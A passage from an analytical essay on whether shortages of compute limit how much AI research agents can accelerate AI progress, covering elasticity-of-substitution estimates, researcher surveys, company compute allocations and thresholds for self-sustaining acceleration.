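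If a company minimises its costs, σ also describes how it responds to prices. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, it uses about σ% more compute per researcher. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with σ at 0.7 uses 62% more compute per researcher, so its compute bill shrinks relative to its wage bill. With σ at 2.58, it uses six times as much, and its compute bill triples relative to its wage bill.

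The table shows research effort when compute stays the same, labour grows and the two inputs have equal weights.

| Research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 900 times | 4.5 | 30 | about 300 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.7, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −0.43, and 900^(−0.43) is 0.054. Research effort is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.054)^(−2.33), or about 4.5. As labour increases further, the second term shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5, a limit the company can't exceed by adding researchers unless it also gets more compute.

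The three columns barely differ in the first row, so a company could double its research staff and still have little idea what its σ was.

These results also depend on giving compute and labour equal weights. In a company that minimises costs, γ is compute's share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, γ would be two-thirds, and 900 times the labour would raise research effort 2.4-fold, 10-fold or 160-fold, compared with 4.5-fold, 30-fold or 300-fold with equal weights.

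### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The years they list for each company add up to only 25.) They regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute, with a separate constant for each company, and took the slope as σ.

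Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, so the method assumes that researchers' share of employees stayed constant. The best wage figures come from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, but many of the others come from job postings and salary websites. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using each year.

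This regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. A second version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those whose results hold for the largest models, and added the compute of the company's training runs to the regression. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

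| Sample or method | Observations | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but one of them puts the estimate for the first version at 0.89, which is below 1. With that value, multiplying labour by 900 would raise research effort about 15-fold, rather than 300-fold. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

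The first version also has a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve. Compute became cheaper in the same years that researchers learned how capable larger models could be. That discovery alone would have led companies to buy far more compute per employee, but the regression attributes the increase to the lower price, so its estimate of σ is too high.

### Why the same history gives two answers

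A simplified history with invented round numbers shows how the two versions diverge. Suppose that over some period the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, a company's headcount grows tenfold, and its experimental compute and largest training run both grow 10,000-fold.

Compute per researcher has then risen 1,000-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 10³ is 1,000, σ is 3.

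But a near-frontier experiment now takes 10,000 times as much compute. Even with compute at a tenth of its former price, each experiment costs 1,000 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of these experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per researcher have fallen tenfold. A 1,000-fold rise in relative price has caused only a tenfold fall in use per researcher, which makes σ one-third.

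Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, a third of training compute, to every company in every year. This assumption is why the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant in the real data. The ratio is probably too low, but if it is equally wrong every year, the error changes only the regression's constant. A change in the true ratio over time would bias both estimates, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could then be badly wrong.

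If experimental compute in the invented history had grown only 1,000-fold, the two values of σ would be 2 and 0.67 instead of 3 and 0.33. If it had grown 100,000-fold, they would be 4 and 0. So if experimental compute has grown more slowly than training compute, the true values are closer to each other and to 1 than the published ones.

The assumption that experimental compute is always a third of training compute causes another problem in the second regression. Controlling for training compute also controls for experimental compute, so only headcount can vary with prices. The −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1% more employees when wages were 1% higher relative to compute prices. This is very weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

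One of the paper's arguments against the first version is that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if that version were correct. This argument is weaker because training compute is also part of the regression's outcome variable, so adding it will tend to change the estimate whichever version is correct.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's earlier findings "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining researchers, AI and experiments. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham say they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, including a shortage of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which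 models AI replacing human labour in research, says experimental compute "could be a strong complement to research labor" but leaves a full account of it to future work.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have much better data on factories than on AI research. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, and researchers at Epoch AI have used this figure as a guide to AI. If AI research is similar, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only about fivefold. Tom Davidson sets out this argument and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates of σ from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to maximum speeds of between 2 and 100 times today's.

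One of his replies is that such studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while the argument applies them to changes of several hundredfold or more. The first row of the earlier table shows how little can be learned from a twofold change. But this objection only makes the true value more uncertain, since labour could turn out to be a worse substitute at the extremes, once researchers have used up the easy ways to save compute.

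Davidson also notes that estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory with too few machines can do little about it this year, but within ten years it may have redesigned its whole process. He thinks AI researchers who work very fast could reorganise research in days or weeks. They might, but they would probably have to run experiments to test whether the new methods worked, and those would take as long as before. The long-run evidence is also ambiguous. Labour and capital have kept fairly stable shares of national income, which fits a σ of 1, but also fits a lower σ if technology has steadily made labour more productive.

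A stronger reply is that researchers can run better experiments instead of more of them. The manufacturing studies compare different numbers of workers, but not workers of different ability or speed. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

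Whether better researchers raise the ceiling depends on what they do. If they only write code faster, they count as extra labour, and the ceiling at σ = 0.7 is still 5. If they design experiments that each teach the company twice as much, the effect is the same as doubling its compute, and the ceiling rises to 10. A company short of chips therefore benefits much more from researchers who design better experiments. The gain may be smaller than the survey implies, because the best researchers at a company already influence which experiments everyone else runs. A hundred people with equally good judgement might also recommend many of the same experiments.

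Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments, unless they have to grow along with the largest training run. Davidson doubts that they have to, because algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as experiments near that size have become rarer. A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and use the compute this frees for experiments close to their current size, although it would forgo the gains from a larger model during that time.

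He also argues that a company needs only one way around the shortage. It might, for instance, write better software for using an existing model, which takes little training compute. This is a good reason not to assume that every kind of research has the same σ. But the approaches that need the least compute may also be the first to stop yielding gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential. Perfecting the code would double its speed, but no further improvement would be possible.

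Davidson's best guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which would give a 10- to 30-fold rise in research effort from 900 times the labour. He bases this largely on his judgement that a ceiling below 10-fold is implausible, given everything a vast number of excellent researchers could do. Because this estimate of σ comes largely from a judgement about how fast research could go, it isn't independent evidence of that speed.

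### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the results of March 2024 interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario, an AI company would replace each employee with 30 AI copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the cognitive labour. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

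| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of normal progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to 5 or more |

Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. They disagreed about whether the constraint would tighten. Researcher 4 expected quick early gains and then a sharp slowdown, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

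The five researchers disagreed most about the benefit of dividing staff and chips better between projects. Researcher 5 thought this would speed up a whole project by 5%, and researcher 3 thought 10- to 100-fold. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, and researcher 3 thought tenfold. One interviewee warned that some techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, may help a large model a lot but a small one not at all. Estimates of the speed-up from better experimental design ranged from 10% to fivefold. One sceptic argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose.

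If all progress came from research, speed-ups of 1.5 to 20 times would correspond to a σ between about 0.4 and 0.93, with equal weights. If half of normal progress comes from growth in compute, which the scenario doesn't accelerate, research would have to go 2 to 39 times as fast to produce the same overall speed-ups, and σ would be between 0.5 and about 1.05. Both ranges include the manufacturing estimate and overlap with Davidson's.

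*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) considers the reverse case, a company with much less labour. Its NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100s and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers and engineers, none better than NormalCorp's median, and a week to work. It has 500 million H100s, so both companies have the same total compute, 10 million chip-years. The comparison ignores any difficulty in spreading a job over that many chips.

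Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They then imagine AutomatedCorp, which has the same total compute but 50 years of working time and 200,000 workers, all as good as the world's best. They argue that if losing so much labour would slow research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

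The argument depends on that symmetry, which disappears when σ is low. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for people getting in each other's way, so that each step changes effective labour by a factor of roughly 150, leaving aside differences in skill. With σ at 1 and equal weights, research would be 12 times slower at SlowCorp and 12 times faster at AutomatedCorp. With σ at 0.7, it would be nearly 40 times slower at SlowCorp but only 4 times faster at AutomatedCorp. It is therefore consistent to think SlowCorp is hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

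Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection, comparing it to a farm where a hundredth of the water would ruin the wheat but a hundred times as much would hardly help. They reply that it would be a strange coincidence if human researchers were just fast enough to make full use of the available compute. Slower-thinking aliens with the same chips could make the same argument about their own speed, and they would be wrong. Compute for AI research has also grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012, but research has not reached a point where only one input matters.

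The balance between labour and compute is partly deliberate, though, because companies choose how much of each to buy. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that no amount of money can buy people who think 50 times as fast. The growth in compute is good evidence against a low σ for raw compute, since at σ = 0.7 the extra chips alone could have raised research effort only fivefold. It is much weaker evidence if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown far less, if at all.

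All five researchers expected some speed-up, but none expected anything close to 300-fold. Their view deserves some weight because researchers at these companies know things that the spending data don't show, such as how often a small test is good enough and how long they wait for chips to try good ideas. Their judgement is less useful for choosing between 3-fold and 20-fold, because none of them has seen a company with even ten times the labour and the same compute. The interviewers also found them through their own professional networks, and the answers predate both reasoning models and the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

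### An experiment to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomised trials, which would avoid most of the problems with company data. The organisers would randomly assign each team's labour and compute, so neither amount could reflect the team's expectations or the state of the market. Every team would work on the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

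The trial would have to vary both labour and compute, because a small gain from extra labour could mean either that σ is low or that labour has a low weight. Four groups of teams are enough to distinguish these explanations. The table shows the progress each group would make, relative to an ordinary team, if the weights are equal.

| Team | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labour and compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
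| Ten times the labour | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Ten times the compute | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Ten times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At σ = 1, the separate gains multiply to give the combined gain, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. Their product is only 5.8 at σ = 0.7, so the teams with both do better than the product, and 21 at σ = 2.58, so the teams with both do worse. Comparing the combined gain with this product shows whether σ is above or below 1, even if the weights are unequal.

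Differences in luck and talent would make the results noisy. Suppose otherwise identical teams typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. If the organisers multiplied the inputs by ten, the trial would need about 27 teams in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a σ of 0.7 from 1. If they only doubled the inputs, it would need about 3,000.

Even the smaller trial would be expensive. If an ordinary team had two researchers and 16 H100s for three months, the 108 teams would need nearly 1,200 researchers and, at $2 per chip-hour, about $42 million of compute. AI agents could do some of the work more cheaply, but the result might not apply to human researchers.

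The organisers would also have to test each team's method on a model much larger than the ones it experimented with. They could give some teams a larger target model but no extra compute, to find out whether experiments have to grow along with the final run, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. A three-month trial would still measure σ only in the short run, before teams had learned to work with an unusual mix of people and chips. It would also provide little direct evidence about the effect of 900 times the labour.

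A large AI company could run a cheaper version by randomly giving some existing teams extra chips or staff and comparing their progress. Companies could also help without running a trial by publishing their spending on experimental compute over time and the number of researchers and engineers they employ at each level of seniority, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. With those figures, Whitfill and Wu could repeat their regressions without assuming that experimental compute is always a third of training compute.

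## Does handing research to AI agents ease the shortage or deepen it?

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent needs chips to run, and they come from the same stock as those used for the experiments it is supposed to help with. Research still speeds up if agents do enough useful work, but faster research makes each remaining chip-hour more valuable, so the shortage can get worse at the same time.

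### What experiments lose

Suppose a company moves some of its experimental compute to internal inference to run agents. The table shows how much its total research labour, human and artificial, would have to grow just to keep research effort the same, based on the CES formula with equal weights.

| Experimental compute moved to agents | Labour needed, σ = 1 | Labour needed, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
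| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.12 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 49 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | no amount is enough |

Moving the first tenth of the compute to agents is easy to justify under either assumption, because they only have to add 11 or 12% to the company's labour to make up for the lost compute. Moving three-quarters is a reasonable bet at σ = 1 but a very bad one at σ = 0.7.

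Even agents that need hardly any chips make compute scarcer, in the sense that an extra chip-hour of experiments becomes more valuable. If agents double a company's research labour, that value rises by 41% at σ = 1 and by 58% at σ = 0.7. Agents can write the code for new tests quickly, so the company has more experiments worth running on the same number of chips.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Compute rental prices did rise for most of 2026, but customer demand can explain that even if research contributed nothing.

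### What agents can save

Agents can also cut the compute that research needs. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the draft model for speculative decoding, Sol launched and monitored the training runs itself and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. Failed runs took 10% of the chip-hours in the Moshi speech project. Agents that prevented half of that waste would free 5% of the project's chip-hours, which would offset a good part of the compute used for their own inference.

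Broken experiments also take up researchers' time. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues with them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), attendance fell during the year, and one team has stopped holding them.

Running fewer pointless experiments would save more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This advantage saves compute only if the company cancels the experiments the model advises against.

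In another Anthropic test, nine agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the humans. The task also had a score that showed them whether an attempt had worked, which research often lacks.

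### How much compute the agents use

Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share must have been 1% or less, since the final one can't exceed 100%. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles in six months, so if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, the rest of OpenAI's research would still have about 80% more chips than all of its research had before. But another fivefold rise in the share would give agents half of the total.

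By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, enough in a week to pay for the $46,000 ablation study described earlier. OpenAI pays less than the API price, but it didn't say how much less. Its research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and they had overtaken human labour only in June.

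According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The safety test used $22.50 of compute per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost about $1.5 billion a quarter, or some 15% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure. The true figure could be much lower, because the $22.50 may include experiments that the agents ran, and many of the 30,000 probably do simpler work.

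All these numbers come from the companies, and neither has published the most important one for this question, how its R&D compute is split between agents and experiments. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in a sample week in July. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of any company's R&D spending goes to inference.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes compute as the main limit on its research today. OpenAI calls it "another gating factor for progress" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The company ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but notes that its available compute had also grown. Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace, but The Decoder reports that the company has named human code review as the new bottleneck.

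A shift in OpenAI's chip allocations is better evidence of its shortage than these statements are. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for those chips. That work was presumably less valuable, since it wasn't already running, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much less.

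### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating if the numbers of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

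The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. On that assumption, research effort had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by some factor raises the ECI by about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7.1 points (6.5 × ln 3).

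The remaining term is the percentage increase in research effort per extra point of ECI, and it has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15%. At exactly that rate, a gain of 7.1 points triples research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that rate.

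Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code in February 2025, agents gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a gain of 7.1 points would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, but it would have to triple.

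The threshold is sensitive to its inputs.

| Assumption | Return to research | Effect of algorithms on capabilities | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 6.5 | 18% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| Inference is 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold a year | 0.86 | 6.5 | 18% |
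| Better algorithms add half as many ECI points | 1.0 | 3.25 | 31% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for both the 2.5-fold and 10-fold rates, although the 2.5-fold estimate covers only pre-training. With the 10-fold rate, the threshold falls below their 9% and the conclusion reverses. The fourth row illustrates what OpenAI's 100-fold growth might do. Cunningham and colleagues left it out because they didn't know how much companies spend on agents, and because their figure for algorithmic progress predates the agents. The last row could apply if many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and those runs stop growing.

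The 9% estimate is even less certain. It relies on a staff survey that Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstates the benefit. The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8. The estimate also assumes that research speeds up as much as staff do, although research also needs compute. These problems could bias the estimate, mostly upward. But the 9% is an average over more than a year. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold.

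A shortage of compute can weaken the loop in two ways. As agents multiply, compute for experiments becomes scarce, and the same percentage increase in labour adds less to research effort. At σ = 0.7, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by 0.5% at first but by only 0.27% once labour has grown tenfold. Compute for inference can also run short, since a company might have a model that can do a researcher's job but only enough chips to run a few copies. The calibration leaves out a slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips.

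### More copies or better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits improvement in AI research agents into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that the agents can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they get from each chip on those tasks. The paper argues that if the numbers of chips and staff stay fixed, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

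A numerical example shows why, using the paper's σ of 0.61, which here describes how easily one research task can replace another. If AI can do half of all tasks, unlimited compute would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff produce alone, because output is still limited by the half that people must do. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 366 times. But if the chips can supply only as much work as the human staff do, output only doubles, however many tasks AI can do.

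The calibration estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to happen. The return for capability, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. The acceleration never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

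The 49% is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still too weak, because they examine whether the condition holds with today's models, while the other paper examines whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends continued. The 49% also accounts only for inference compute, not for experiments or training runs, so anyone who thinks these limit research should put the chance lower.

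*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute "mixed". Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If those estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

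Chan and colleagues are most unsure, when it comes to compute, whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion, though it might if researchers can keep extrapolating from small runs. They also estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the AI equivalent of millions of top researchers, but using all its chips this way would leave none for experiments.

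### Why eight times the code has not meant twice the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024, according to Kwa (2026). By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI R&D work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reports. Anthropic considers a doubling of the overall pace of progress a dramatic acceleration. In April, when it described Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had seen.

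Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a simple way to check this. It assumes that

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

and that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, research goes 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times. The table applies the formula to several estimates and adds a case in which experimental compute grows as fast as staff speed.

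| Speed of staff | Progress, same experimental compute | Progress, experimental compute keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's best guess) | 1.18 times | 1.37 times |
| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound) | 1.31 times | 1.67 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 1.75 times | 3 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times | 3.9 times |

Under these assumptions, a shortage of experimental compute kept progress from doubling only if staff work between 2.5 and 5.3 times as fast. Below 2.5, progress wouldn't have doubled even if experimental compute had kept up. Redwood Research admits the exponents are guesses, and its estimate of 1.55 is a low-confidence guess too. But it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the true figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

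Several things besides compute could explain why eight times the code has brought such modest speed-ups. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it used to take half their time and nothing else got faster, even instant coding would only double their output. Kwa nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but agents may well write longer code than people do, or do low-value jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

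People also still have to check and steer the agents' work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as with code that has to run faster, and less with designing new models. If agents make half of a training run's computation ten times as efficient and leave the other half unchanged, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. A training run can also last three months or more, so an improvement that agents find in the spring may not reach customers until the autumn.

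Outsiders can do little to narrow the range of estimates. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even METR, which had seen that evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

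## Do companies with more compute make faster progress?

If compute limits research, the companies with the most compute should improve their models fastest, unless others make up for having less with better staff or ideas. Testing this requires figures for each company's compute and the quality of its models, but outsiders can only roughly estimate the compute.

### Five American companies

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. They cover all the chips each developer used, including those that served customers.

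| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Its interval is wide because Google uses chips for many other things. According to Epoch AI, Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents but says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta's interval is wide too, because the company also needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

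Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. By the table's central estimates, Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power, or 74% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill for 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. The bill may be a better guide to the compute used to develop the models of early 2026, because it covers the whole year and Anthropic may have added many of its chips near the end.

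Anthropic nevertheless shared or held the lead for much of 2026. In May, Epoch AI ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two in coding by agents, ahead of Google DeepMind. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. It scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two.

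Five companies are too few to reveal a relationship unless it is very strong. Suppose the only exception to the compute ranking was Anthropic, which ranked third in compute but first in progress, and the other four ranked exactly in order of compute. Chance alone would still produce an order at least that close to the compute ranking about 12% of the time.

Anthropic's lead is also weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it seems. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. Anthropic spent at least 51% of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later. If those shares also apply to the chips in the table, Anthropic had 70% to 90% as much R&D compute as OpenAI.

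A modest advantage in staff could offset a difference of that size. In the CES formula with equal weights, a company with 70% of its rival's compute needs 1.4 times as much research labour to match the rival's research effort if σ is 1, and 1.5 times as much if σ is 0.7. More skilled researchers count as extra labour. With only 40% of the compute, as the cloud bills suggest, the company would need 2.5 or 4.6 times as much labour, respectively. Anthropic's success is therefore hard to reconcile with a low σ only if the cloud bills are the right measure of its compute.

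The December 2025 ranking may also have been out of date by the time Fable 5.2 took the lead. Anthropic had since rented Colossus 1, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May it was still trying to catch up. Its AI researchers had only recently gained access to much of that compute. According to outside estimates, Meta divided its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommending content in mid-2025. It gave frontier AI priority only late in the year, and a model released in early 2026 could have gained little from chips that arrived a few months earlier. By late November Meta was ahead of every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index, which is consistent with compute taking time to have an effect. But Meta had also offered top researchers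 enormous pay packages, so compute can't account for all of its progress.

### Scarcity in China

American export controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on compute, meaning an outside event that changes one factor for some groups and not for others. Since 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to ship chips such as the H100 to China.

At first, Chinese developers had more trouble serving their models than training them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped some rankings after its release in July 2025, but within days the company apologised for the model's slowness, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The chip shortage also helps explain why these companies publish their models' weights. An American hosting company with plenty of Nvidia chips can then serve the model, leaving the Chinese developer more of its own chips for other work.

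In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, contrasted OpenAI's research compute with his own team's. "Just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources," he said at a conference in Beijing, as Business Today (2026) reports. Lin was complaining about how Alibaba divides its compute as well as how much it has, and the company could have chosen to serve fewer customers. His description of OpenAI is only partly right, since about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025.

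When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it warned that output would be slow until Huawei shipped its new Ascend chips in large numbers later in the year, according to the South China Morning Post. It priced the Pro version at up to 12 times the smaller Flash version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". A month later, before those chips were due, it made a 75% cut in the Pro price permanent, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. Perhaps demand at the original price was lower than DeepSeek had expected, or it decided that gaining customers mattered more than keeping queues short. Z.ai rations usage by time of day, and one of its older subscription plans deducts three times as much quota for a GLM-5.3 request at peak times.

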